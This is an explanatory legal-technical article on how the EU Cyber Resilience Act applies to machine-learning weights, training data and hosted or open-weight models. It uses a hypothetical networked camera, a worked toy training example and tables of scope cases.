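# How product-security regulation applies to machine-learning models and training data

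## Product-security law and the parts of a machine-learning system

Product-security law sets minimum cybersecurity requirements for goods that contain software or connect to a network, and makes the companies that sell them responsible for meeting those requirements. It covers products such as routers, baby monitors, phone apps and operating systems. The most comprehensive such law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act or CRA. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, together with any remote processing the product needs to function. The CRA excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, and products made exclusively for defence or national security.

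Many of these products now contain machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. The CRA's drafters had conventional software in mind, so applying their terms to a model takes some interpretation, which requires understanding both the legal procedure and the technical parts.

### How EU product law works

EU legislators write "essential requirements", which state a result, such as protecting stored data against manipulation, and leave the method to the manufacturer. European standards bodies can work out detailed methods. The manufacturer checks its own product or pays an independent body to check it, signs a declaration that the product complies, and applies the CE marking. Public authorities mostly intervene after the product is on sale.

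Under the CRA, most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. Article 13(2) requires the manufacturer first to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and then to use the result from planning through to maintenance. Risk here combines the size of a possible loss with its likelihood. The assessment must cover the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, its conditions of use, the assets that need protection and the time it will stay in service. The manufacturer then works out which detailed requirements apply and how to meet them, and must justify in writing any that it leaves out. The assessment matters because a company that never considers whether somebody could tamper with its training images is unlikely to guard against it.

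The assessment goes into the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must complete before the product reaches the market. The documentation also describes the product's design, including how its software components "build on or feed into each other", and contains test reports and a list of the standards applied. The manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years, or for the support period if that is longer.

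Next comes conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the requirements. For most products the manufacturer may do this alone. The European Union sets stricter rules for "important" products, which it divides into two classes:

- Class I includes password managers, routers and smart-home security products. Their makers may assess themselves only if they fully apply a harmonised standard, a Commission specification or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.
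- Class II includes firewalls and hypervisors, the programs that run several operating systems on one machine. Outside assessment is compulsory for these.

A short list of "critical" products, such as smartcards, faces rules at least as strict as those for class II.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. If a product follows one, it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the requirements the standard covers.

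Once the product passes, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Signing the declaration makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's compliance. For pure software, the marking goes on the declaration or the product's website.

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the rules. They can demand internal documents and data, and they can buy products under a cover identity for testing. If a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk and breaks the rules, they can order the manufacturer to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from users. They can also act against a compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers, for example, people's health or safety.

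Fines can apply in addition to such orders. In the European Union, the maximum fine for breaching the essential requirements or the manufacturer's main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €600 million. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for breaching most other duties, including those of importers and distributors, and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

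### What Annex I requires

Annex I sets out the essential requirements in two parts. Part I covers the product itself. It imposes a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and lists thirteen properties the product must have where the risk assessment shows them to be relevant.

A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market, and its default settings must be secure. Its maker must be able to repair it through security updates. The product must keep out unauthorised users, keep data confidential and protect the integrity of "data, personal or other, commands, programs and configuration". It may process only the data that its purpose requires. Its basic functions must stay available after an incident, and it should disrupt other devices as little as possible. The remaining points require it to reduce the openings for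 an attacker, limit the damage from an incident, log security-relevant activity and let users erase their data.

Part II concerns the manufacturer's conduct after the sale. The manufacturer must:

- document the product's components and vulnerabilities, partly through a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in the product's software;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and test the product regularly;
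- publish information about vulnerabilities it has fixed;
- run a disclosure policy and give outsiders an address for reporting flaws;
- distribute security updates securely, promptly and, as a rule, free of charge.

Part II applies in full throughout the support period, which must last at least five years unless people will use the product for less time.

### Timetable, guidance and standards

The CRA takes effect in stages.

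| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The CRA enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | The rules on notified bodies begin to apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must begin reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties begin to apply |

Products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. The reporting duties apply to these older products too. The European Union applies the requirements to each unit, so units that first reach the market in 2028 must comply even if their design launched in 2026.

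The European Commission has published two aids to interpretation. One is a set of frequently asked questions, which it calls a "living document". *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, dates the questions to December 2025. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu, records an update on 2 July 2026.

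The other aid is the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, C(2026) 5252, which followed a public consultation from 3 March to 13 April. According to the announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance has 67 practical examples and covers topics including remote processing, open-source software, substantial modification, support periods and risk assessment.

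The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities and notified bodies will probably use it to interpret the law consistently, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Jones Day. Sources disagree on whether the European Commission has formally adopted the guidance. Orrick treats it as adopted on 27 July, while a guide on cyberresilienceact.eu describes it as a draft that will be formally adopted once all the language versions exist. The Commission now offers the text in all 24 languages, so the guide may be out of date.

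Harmonised standards matter more in practice because they bring the presumption of conformity. As of 27 July 2026, the Official Journal had cited none for the CRA, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Drafting has been so slow that the European Commission proposed a "limited adjustment of the timeline" for some of the standards it had requested. Voting has since closed on EN 40000-1-2, the general standard on principles of cyber resilience, according to the testing company Applus+ Laboratories, which expects publication in November 2026. An earlier catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), gives the date as 28 February 2027. The Commission must then assess the published standard before citing it, so a citation by early December 2026 is unlikely but possible.

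### Artificial intelligence in the enacted text

The legislators aimed for "technology-neutral" requirements, and the text adopted in October 2024 contains very little about AI. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears only in a footnote, in the full title of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems. The abbreviation "AI" appears only in recital 51, Article 12 and Article 52(14), always in connection with that Act. "Machine learning" does not appear. "Training" refers to teaching people, and "model" refers to things like a business model or a product model.

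Recital 51 comes close to the subject. For products that the AI Act classes as high-risk, it provides that the risk assessment should consider "data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Data poisoning is tampering with training data, and an adversarial attack alters an input so that a model makes a mistake. Recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

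AI barely appears in the text of the CRA, but products that contain AI are not exempt. Whether the CRA covers a product depends on whether the product can connect to a device or network and on how it reaches the market. A camera with a learned person detector is a product with digital elements, just like a camera without one. The difficulty is deciding what each requirement means for the learned parts.

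### The parts of a machine-learning system

Engineers write a machine-learning system's program code as they would any other software. In a camera, the code reads an image from the sensor, shrinks it to a standard size, carries out the model's arithmetic and passes on the result. Separate training code produced the model and usually stays with the developer.

The weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and they are stored in separate files. A detector small enough for a camera may have a few million weights. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes.

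Some much smaller files accompany the weights. A configuration file records settings such as the number of layers in the model or the score above which a detector reports a person. A language model also needs a tokeniser, which cuts text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list. Altering that list changes the model's input, and so its output, without changing the weights.

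Training data is the set of examples used to determine a model's weights, such as labelled photographs for a detector or large amounts of text for a language model. It rarely ships with the product.

Developers usually build on an existing model. Many download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may obtain, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. They can save the result as a complete new set of weights or as a small file of additions, often called an adapter, which the program combines with the original weights. For a layer whose weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a common kind of adapter stores two smaller tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Multiplying these produces a full-size table of changes to add to the original, but the adapter stores only 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

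### How data becomes weights

A toy detector with two weights shows the process. It takes two measurements from each picture, the height of a moving shape (*x*₁) and its speed (*x*₂), and calculates a score:

score = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

A score above 0.5 means "person". The training data consists of two pictures. Picture A has measurements 2 and 1 and shows a person, so its score should be 1. Picture B has measurements 1 and 3 and shows a cat, so its score should be 0.

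Both weights start at zero. For each picture in turn, the training code calculates the score and subtracts it from the correct answer to get the error. It then adjusts each weight by 0.1 × error × the matching measurement.

| Step | Picture | Score | Error | New *w*₁ | New *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 3 | A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
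| 4 | B | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.2625 | −0.0875 |
| 40 | B | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.598 | −0.199 |

The weights file contains only the two final weights, 0.6 and −0.2. It contains neither picture, although both pictures influenced both weights.

Compare this with a line of ordinary code, such as "if the shape is taller than 1.5, report a person". A reviewer can read that line, see the condition and the action, and judge whether it is right. The entry "−0.2" contains no condition and no action. It is a quantity that the program multiplies by a measurement, for every picture, and its effect depends on the other weight. A real model passes its results through many layers of such arithmetic, with millions or billions of weights. Researchers can investigate by experiment what groups of weights do, but nobody can review the file line by line as they would a program. (Some file formats, such as Python's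 pickle, can carry executable code alongside the weights. That code is an ordinary program and a separate hazard.)

Suppose an attacker changes one label, marking picture B as a person. The same training code now produces weights of 0.4 and 0.2. A new picture with measurements 1 and 2 used to score 0.2, which meant no person. It now scores 0.8, so the detector raises a false alarm. The program code is identical in both cases, and the new weights look no more suspicious than the old ones.

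### An example: the home camera

A hypothetical product can illustrate how the CRA's terms apply to these questions. A company sells a networked home camera in the EU under its own brand. The camera has two machine-learning functions, a person detector and a voice assistant.

The detector runs on the camera. The camera company downloaded another organisation's open-weight model and fine-tuned it on a dataset of labelled images bought from a supplier. For the assistant, the camera records the user's speech and sends the request over the internet to a language model that another company runs on its servers. The camera company never holds that model's weights.

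| Part | Person detector | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | On the camera | Partly on the camera, partly on the host's servers |
| Weights | Downloaded, then fine-tuned; on the camera | On the host's servers |
| Tokeniser | None, since the input is an image | On the host's servers |
| Configuration | On the camera | Split between the camera company and the host |
| Training data | The publisher's original data, plus the bought images | Chosen and held by the host |

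The company probably cannot assess the camera's conformity itself. The European Union lists security cameras among the smart-home products in class I, and the camera belongs there because of its core function. General-purpose smart-home assistants are also in class I, but building one into another product does not by itself put that product in the class. Without a harmonised standard, Commission specification or suitable certification scheme to follow, the company would have to submit the camera to a notified body, which would have to judge the detector's weights against requirements that do not refer to weights.

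## Whether model weights and datasets count as software

The notified body in that example would have to judge the detector's weights because they are inside a camera, which is clearly a regulated product. If a company sold the same weights file by itself, as a download, the CRA would apply only if the file counted as software. The same is true of a dataset, and the legal definition of software does not fit either one well.

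### The definitions

The European Union uses five connected definitions in Article 3.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Software, Article 3(4) | "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code" |
| Hardware, Article 3(5) | "a physical electronic information system", or any part of one that can process, store or transmit digital data |
| Component, Article 3(6) | "software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system" |
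| Electronic information system, Article 3(7) | a system, "including electrical or electronic equipment", that can process, store or transmit digital data |
| Product with digital elements, Article 3(1) | "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions"; the term also takes in software or hardware components "being placed on the market separately" |

By definition, a "component" or "product with digital elements" must be software or hardware. Hardware must be physical, so a downloaded file can qualify only as software, and only if it is "computer code". Article 3 does not define that phrase.

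Article 2(1) also requires that the product's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable use involve exchanging data with a device or network. The connection may be direct or indirect, and physical or logical. The law firm CMS, in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, gives a USB charging cable and an industrial sensor with no network interface as examples of products that don't meet this requirement. A logical connection runs through a software interface, which under recital 9 can be an ordinary file, a network socket or an API. A product connects indirectly when it does so as part of a larger system that can itself connect.

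The CRA does not define "data connection" either. The European Commission's consultation draft of March 2026, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), defines it as requiring a sender that deliberately encodes information as digital symbols and a receiver that can decode them. A wall switch that turns on a lamp sends current but no data.

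A weights file would probably meet this condition, because training code writes the numbers in a fixed format and another program reads them from the file. But the condition applies only to things that are already software or hardware, so a file that is neither stays outside the CRA even if it meets the condition.

### The argument that weights are not software

The argument has five premises:

1. A product with digital elements must be software or hardware.
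2. A downloaded weights file is not hardware, because it is not physical.
3. Software consists of computer code.
4. Computer code is either machine code or source code.
5. A weights file contains neither.

A weights file by itself is therefore neither a product with digital elements nor a component, since both must be software or hardware.

Most of this comes from Article 3, but the division into machine code and source code comes from the European Commission's draft guidance. Machine code is "the set of instructions directly executed by a computer's processor". Source code is the set of instructions and statements that a programmer writes in a programming language, which a computer must compile or interpret before running. In its summary of what the final guidance of July 2026 clarified or added, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports no change to this division.

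The final text treats remote use differently from the draft. In the draft, the Commission described a software maker as supplying a new copy whenever a user downloaded a program or gained remote access to it. In the final version, according to Addleshaw Goddard, software is a product only if the user obtains it and runs it on a system on the user's side. The change affects models that people access over the internet, but it doesn't affect the argument about weights, because a downloaded weights file would meet the new test if it counted as software.

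The EU's Official Journal published the guidance on 17 November 2026 as C/2026/6013, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre. Publication should end the doubt about whether the Commission had formally adopted the guidance, although it is still not binding.

The premise that weights contain neither kind of code follows from how a model works. In the toy detector from the previous section, the weights file held two numbers, 0.6 and −0.2. The instructions to multiply, add and compare were all in the program, so a processor could not run the weights file by itself.

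Some of the CRA's wording supports the distinction. Recital 17 refers to "software and data" that people share openly, and the integrity requirement in Annex I lists data, programs and configuration separately. Neither passage defines software, but the legislators would hardly have needed to mention data separately if they had thought of all digital content as software.

The weakest premise is that all code is either machine code or source code. In the draft, the Commission writes that computer code "can generally mean" one or the other, which leaves room for exceptions. For example, Java programs usually reach users as bytecode, a compact set of instructions that another program carries out. Processors don't normally execute bytecode directly and programmers don't normally write it, but Java programs are clearly software. The Commission also treats it as irrelevant whether code is "uncompiled,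 compiled or interpreted".

However, bytecode consists of instructions, as machine code and source code do. The premise therefore still holds if computer code is defined more broadly as instructions for a computer to carry out. An array of numbers does not meet that definition either.

### Objections to the argument

One argument for counting weights as software is that they do the job of a program. They replace the thousands of rules a programmer might once have written to tell a person from a cat. Swapping the weights file in a camera changes what it detects, even though its code stays the same. The legislators wanted the CRA's requirements to be technology-neutral, and recital 10 lists more secure components as one of their aims. The Court of Justice considers a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, and it might consider it strange for the CRA to cover a hand-written detector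 sold alone but not a learned one.

However, Article 3(4) does not define software by whether it controls a product's behaviour. Configuration files also control behaviour, since raising the score at which the camera reports a person from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it report far fewer people, yet Annex I lists configuration separately from programs. Similarly, a shop's price list determines what its till charges, but few people would call the list software. The argument from the CRA's purpose is also weaker than it looks, because even if weights are not software, the CRA protects anyone who buys a finished product containing them.

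A programmer could type the toy detector's weights into the program itself, as "if 0.6 × height − 0.2 × speed is more than 0.5, report a person". That line is source code. Moving the two weights into a separate file would not change how the camera behaves, but on the narrow reading they would no longer count as software. A company could then decide whether its model was software by where it stored the weights.

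This result is awkward, and a court might dislike it, but it shows only that code can contain numbers. Companies also have limited scope to avoid regulation by keeping weights in a separate file, since the file is useless without a program to load it, and a company that sells the two together is selling software.

A file can be software even if no machine can run it as delivered, so the fact that a weights file cannot run by itself does not settle the matter either. In one of the draft's examples, company A licenses source code to company B in a text file. Company B has to adapt and compile the code before using it, but company A has still placed a product on the market. However, the text file qualifies because it contains instructions, which a weights file lacks.

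The European Commission contrasts this example with product liability law, which decides when makers must pay for harm that defective products cause. Recital 13 of the Product Liability Directive treats the contents of digital files, such as e-books or "mere source code", as information and not as a product. The Commission therefore reads the CRA more broadly than the directive, and calling weights information is not enough to keep them outside the CRA.

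A more practical objection is that publishers rarely distribute weights alone. They usually include a configuration file and any tokeniser, and sometimes code that loads the model, in which case the bundle contains software. But many weights files use a common format that widely used, independent libraries can load, so a seller can leave out the loading code and supply only the weights.

Whether weights count as software can depend more on the file format than on the packaging. A Python pickle file is a series of instructions, much like bytecode, that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects, so it can carry executable code along with the weights. ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, stores the weights with a list of the operations the model performs. A program works through that list much as an interpreter works through a script. A safetensors file holds only tables of numbers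 and a short header describing them.

If software must contain instructions, there is a fair case for treating an ONNX file as software but almost none for a safetensors file, even if both hold the same model. The argument that weights are not software is strong only for files that contain nothing but numbers and their labels, so a seller would have to check what its file contains before relying on that argument.

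The narrow reading is probably right for such files, because it fits the wording of Article 3 and leaves only a small gap in protection. No official source has confirmed it. The draft's chapter on scope does not mention machine-learning models, and neither Addleshaw Goddard nor CMS reports any passage about weights in the final text. The Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* do not try to cover the law's full scope. The main duties do not apply until December 2027, so a ruling from the Court of Justice is probably years away.

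An answer could come sooner from separate guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions*, reported that the drafters' first list of questions included scope and definitions. In June 2026 the Commission tentatively aimed to adopt this guidance by the end of the year, according to the minutes in *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (European Commission, 2026). The minutes mention security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting as topics, but not the definition of software, so the guidance may not deal with weights.

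### Five cases

The entries in the table apply when a company supplies the item commercially in the EU, the item meets the data-connection condition, and any weights files contain only numbers.

| Case | If weights are not software | If weights are software |
|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the camera | In scope as part of the camera | In scope as part of the camera |
| Weights sold alone | Out of scope | In scope as a software product |
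| Model packaged with its runtime | In scope as part of the package | In scope as part of the package |
| Dataset sold alone | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Dataset shipped inside a product for lookup | In scope as part of the product | In scope as part of the product |

#### Weights built into the camera

The camera company is responsible for the whole camera, including its learned parts, even when it uses another organisation's weights. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance treats anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, whether they bought the components or adapted them.

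The company could not avoid this by having the camera download the weights when the user first switched it on. In its draft, the European Commission gives the example of a network printer whose drivers the user downloads from the manufacturer's website. The printer and the drivers are one product because the printer cannot work without them. The passage is about software, but the same reasoning applies to weights, because a camera that the company advertises as detecting people cannot detect them without its weights.

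#### Weights sold alone

Suppose the publisher of the original detector sells its weights as a bare file of numbers, and each buyer loads them with its own program. On the narrow reading the publisher has no duties under the CRA. On the broad reading it is a manufacturer, with a risk assessment to write and a CE marking to apply. (Whether giving weights away free counts as commercial supply is a separate question, which turns on the rules for open-source software.)

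Even on the broad reading, the publisher's responsibility would be limited. In the draft's licensing example, company A is responsible for the source code it licensed but not for company B's changes. By the same logic, a seller of weights would be responsible for the file it sold but not for a buyer's fine-tuning.

The draft also treats all copies of a version of standalone software supplied digitally as reaching the market on the day the manufacturer first offers that version. If a publisher first offered version 1.0 of its weights in November 2027, a copy downloaded in 2029 would still count as a 2027 product and be covered by the exemption for older products. A camera leaving the factory in 2029 would not be exempt, because the rules apply to each unit of hardware separately. Members of the European Commission's expert group raised this difference in June 2026, according to the Commission's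 minutes.

Under the draft, when a company supplies software on a flash drive, the product is the drive with the software on it. The drive is hardware whatever it contains, because it is a physical object that stores digital data and connects to a computer. A company that sold bare weights on its own branded drive would therefore be selling a regulated product, while under the narrow reading the same weights sold as a download would fall outside the CRA. Few companies are likely to sell models this way, but the example shows how much coverage under the narrow reading depends on the form of delivery.

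#### A model packaged with its runtime

A desktop application that contains a language model and a runtime, the program that carries out the model's arithmetic, is a simple case because the user obtains the application and runs it locally. The final guidance also covers browser extensions and apps made with web technology if the maker packages them to run on the user's device, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. The weights inside such an application have the same status as the weights inside the camera.

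A weights file that comes with a few lines of loading code is harder to classify. The European Commission's draft does not count "sample or demo code" in tutorials or training materials as placed on the market, so a ten-line example in the instructions would probably not make the download a software product. Code that the model needs to run, such as a program that defines its layers, is more likely to make it one.

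#### A dataset sold alone

The labelled images that the camera company bought contain no instructions, and the case for calling them software is weaker than the case for weights. The camera uses the weights in its calculations, while the images stay on the company's computers and affect the camera only through the weights derived from them. A supplier could still come within the CRA by selling the images with a program, such as a tool for viewing or relabelling them, because the tool would itself be software.

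#### A dataset shipped inside a product for lookup

Suppose the camera also recognises couriers' uniforms by comparing each picture with 5,000 reference images in its memory. Like the training images, the reference images are not software, and a supplier that sold them separately would be outside the CRA. Inside the camera they are part of a regulated product, since the uniform detector would not work without them. They also need protection because the camera reads them while it runs. An attacker who replaced one could change the result immediately, whereas changes to training images held elsewhere would have no effect until the model was retrained.

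The images would still be in scope if the company moved them to its own server. Recital 11 describes an app that needs a database, which the manufacturer provides through a service it developed. The European Union counts that service as remote data processing, which makes it part of the product.

### What depends on the answer

The classification matters most to companies that sell models on their own. If weights are software, such a company must handle vulnerabilities in its model throughout the support period and report those that attackers are exploiting. If they are not, that work falls on the buyer who builds the weights into a product. The buyer may know little about how the seller trained the model and may be unable to correct the model alone, so its contract would need to require the seller to provide information and fixes. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to review their supplier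 contracts with this in mind.

The classification also affects duties that refer to "components". The European Union defines a software bill of materials as a record of the "components included in the software elements" of a product, and a component must be software or hardware. On a literal reading, if weights are not software, they need not appear in this record. On the same reading, a manufacturer would not have to report flaws in the weights to whoever maintains them, because that duty also applies to components.

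The camera maker has to secure the weights whether or not they count as software. Under Article 6, a company may supply a product only if the product as a whole meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I, which protect data as well as programs. If an attacker replaced the detector's weights with a version that ignored anyone in a red coat, the camera would miss an intruder in a red coat however a court classified the file. The company's risk assessment has to take that possibility into account.

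## Who is responsible for a hosted, open-weight or fine-tuned model

The camera company must secure the whole camera, although other organisations made much of what it contains. Suppose this time it hires a specialist firm to fine-tune the person detector. A developer trained the original model and published its weights, which a hosting platform stores for download. The camera company builds the fine-tuned model into the camera, and a shop sells the camera. Another company hosts the language model behind the voice assistant. Each party's duties depend on what it supplies, whether it does so commercially, and under whose name.

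| Party | What it does | Position under the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes the original weights | No duties if weights are not software. If they are, a manufacturer's duties for a commercial release, or lighter duties for a free, open-source one that it goes on supporting |
| Hosting platform | Stores the files for download | Normally no duties for other people's models |
| Fine-tuner | Retrains the model for the camera company | Like the developer, responsible at most for the file it supplies |
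| Camera company | Builds the model into a camera and sells it under its own brand | A manufacturer's duties for the whole camera |
| Host of the assistant | Runs a general language model for many customers | No CRA duties for the camera, but possibly duties under other EU law on cloud services |
| Importer or shop | Brings the camera into the EU or resells it | Must check the CE marking and paperwork. Takes on a manufacturer's duties if it uses its own brand or substantially modifies the camera |

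The camera company keeps its duties when it hires a specialist, because the CRA's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has a product developed for it. The hosting platform does not have these duties because, under recital 20, merely hosting products on an open repository does not count as making them available on the market.

The law firm CMS writes that a manufacturer is liable for third-party components "as for its own software". The European Commission writes more precisely, in its draft guidance of March 2026, that a company that builds an open-source component into its product must make the product comply, but does not become responsible for the component's own compliance. Article 13(5) requires the company to exercise "due diligence" over the component, which means working out what the product needs from it and checking that it provides that. The camera company therefore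 does not have to write a risk assessment for the developer's model as a separate product, but it cannot blame the developer if the camera is insecure.

### The test for remote data processing

A hosted model is not a product by itself, because the final guidance of July 2026 excludes software that users only reach over the internet. It can still be part of the camera if it counts as remote data processing. Article 3(2) sets three conditions:

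1. The processing takes place at a distance.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

Whether processing happens at a distance is rarely in dispute. The European Commission's draft describes it as processing that typically happens outside the user's own environment. A server qualifies whether it is on the manufacturer's premises, in a rented data centre or close to the device.

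The second condition covers every function, including minor ones. Without its voice assistant, the camera would still record but could not answer a spoken question, so the assistant's processing meets the condition. This is true even if the user can do the same job with buttons. The Commission excludes remote analysis of data that a manufacturer collects purely for statistics or future product development. If the camera company uploads footage only to train next year's detector, that processing is not part of the camera, although the company must still consider whether the upload creates a risk. The training servers are probably not part of the camera either, since they resemble the internal systems for building and releasing software that the Commission excludes.

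Sources disagree on whether the servers that deliver updates, such as new model weights, are part of the product. Orrick reports that the final guidance excludes infrastructure for distributing security updates. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, counts a manufacturer's own over-the-air update service as part of the product. The draft offers some support for both views, because it lists receiving updates among a product's functions but excludes the distribution of security updates "to edge locations". They could both be right if the product includes the service that the camera contacts but not the internal systems that copy files between servers. The camera company would be wise to treat that service as part of the product.

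The third condition is usually the deciding one for hosted models. According to the European Commission, software is "under the responsibility" of the manufacturer when a supplier builds it solely for that manufacturer, to its specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result. Licensing a service that the supplier offers to all its customers is not enough, even if the service is slightly modified. It makes no difference who operates the software.

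*What is considered remote data processing?* (2025), from the ORC Working Group, a group of open-source organisations, omits this condition and counts any user-facing feature that relies on remote processing. This answer is too broad, and the group labels it an unreviewed draft.

### Two ways to host the assistant

Suppose first that the camera company runs the assistant itself. It downloads an open-weight language model, writes a program that receives the user's request and returns an answer, and runs both on rented servers. The hosted system is part of the camera because the processing is remote, the assistant needs it, and the company wrote the software. The company must therefore include the system in the risk assessment and apply the essential requirements to it. The Commission reaches the same result for an industrial robot that sends camera images to its maker's remote service, which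 calculates where a part is and tells the robot to pick it up. In both cases, the rented hardware is outside the product. The downloaded model is a third-party component, and the company must exercise due diligence over it.

If the company sends each request to another firm's general-purpose language model through its public interface, the hosted model does not count as remote data processing and so is not part of the camera. The processing is just as remote and necessary, but the camera company neither designed the software nor commissioned it.

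Some arrangements fall between these two:

| Arrangement | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A contractor builds a model service only for the camera company, which owns it | Part of the camera |
| The company uses a general model and writes its standing instructions | Not part of the camera |
| The provider fine-tunes its general model on the company's examples | Probably not part of the camera |
| The company uploads its own weights to a provider's standard hosting service | Unclear |

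The Commission does not treat changing the settings of a ready-made online application as designing it, and writing standing instructions for a model is similar. A fine-tuned copy of the provider's model is harder to classify, but "slightly modified version" is a fair description if the company only licenses the copy.

Uploaded weights are a harder case because Article 3(2) refers to the design of the software. If weights are not software, the only software involved is the provider's, and the model would fall outside the camera even though the company trained it. However, the Commission includes applications that a manufacturer deploys on a provider's ready-made platform, whether the manufacturer created or acquired them. Weights play a similar role, since they determine the answers while the provider supplies the platform that runs them. The aim in Recital 11 is also for manufacturers to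 secure their products "in their entirety", wherever the processing happens. A cautious company would therefore treat the uploaded model as part of the camera.

The test gives companies some incentive to buy in a model rather than run their own. A company that runs its own may also face overlapping duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential and digital services. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the final text leaves this overlap unresolved. But a company that buys in a model still has to protect the camera from it.

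### Duties over somebody else's hosted model

When a necessary service fails only the third condition, the manufacturer must treat it much like a third-party component. The consultancy Star says the service itself stays outside the conformity assessment. The notified body would therefore examine how the camera uses the language model but would not certify the model.

Under the draft, the camera company must describe the service in its technical documentation, assess the risks of relying on it, put protections in the camera, and exercise due diligence over the provider. In a comparable example, a bank adds another firm's customer-support chat to its app. The European Commission expects the bank to isolate the chat from the core banking features, control the data that passes between them, and check the content that comes back.

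For the camera, this could mean letting the assistant change the volume but not delete recordings, and accepting only a fixed list of commands from it. If the provider's servers fail, the camera should keep recording. These protections matter because the company cannot redesign the model but can control what effects its answers have.

The company can assess the provider using security certificates, such as one under ISO/IEC 27001, or proof that the provider meets its NIS2 duties. The Commission also suggests putting security guarantees in the contract, including a promise to handle vulnerabilities adequately. Such a promise may help the company recover its losses, but under the CRA, a manufacturer cannot transfer its responsibility to a supplier or a user.

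### Whether open weights are open-source software

Developers of free and open-source software are exempt from most of the CRA if they do not make money from the software. Many organisations call their downloadable models "open source", but under Article 3(48) software qualifies only if its source code is "openly shared" and its licence grants all the rights that make it "freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable".

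A weights file that contains only numbers is probably not software, so its publisher probably needs no exemption. The exemption matters for releases that include code, and it would matter for every release if a court decided that weights are software.

Training data is not source code under the European Commission's definition, even though training code turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into machine code. The definition says source code consists of instructions, and a collection of photographs, for example, contains none. A publisher can therefore keep its training data secret without withholding source code. It is less clear whether it may withhold the training code, which is code but not part of what the user runs.

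The Commission's reason for the condition is that people cannot practically modify or meaningfully reuse software without its source code. This reason applies only partly to weights. Anyone who has the toy detector's two weights, 0.4 and 0.2, can train it further on new pictures without seeing the old ones. But they could not discover from the weights that somebody had labelled a cat as a person, or correct the label and retrain the model from the start.

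A release probably qualifies without the training data if it includes the weights and all the code needed to run them, under a licence that grants every right. Publishing the training code as well would strengthen the case. Weights alone fit the definition badly. If they are not software, the definition cannot apply, and if they are, the publisher has shared nothing that the Commission would recognise as source code.

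Many open-weight models do not qualify as open source because of their licence. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, or require large companies to ask for permission. The Commission writes that users must be able to use the software "without undue restriction", but it does not list acceptable licences. A publisher could argue that a ban on illegal uses is not "undue", but a ban on lawful commercial uses is much harder to reconcile with the requirement that the licence grant all the rights.

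Source code is not openly shared if only paying customers or a limited group can obtain it. A publisher that approves each applicant before releasing its files would probably fail this condition, but one that uses a form that admits everybody might not. The final guidance is somewhat less strict than the draft about where the code is published. According to Orrick, the code may be publicly available "upstream", at the original project, or "downstream", from those who build on it.

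A publisher whose model fails the definition is not automatically a manufacturer. The CRA covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Authorities judge this from factors such as how regularly someone supplies the product and for what purpose. The law probably doesn't cover a student who posts a model under a restrictive licence, but it may well cover a company that does the same to win customers.

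### When a free release is still commercial

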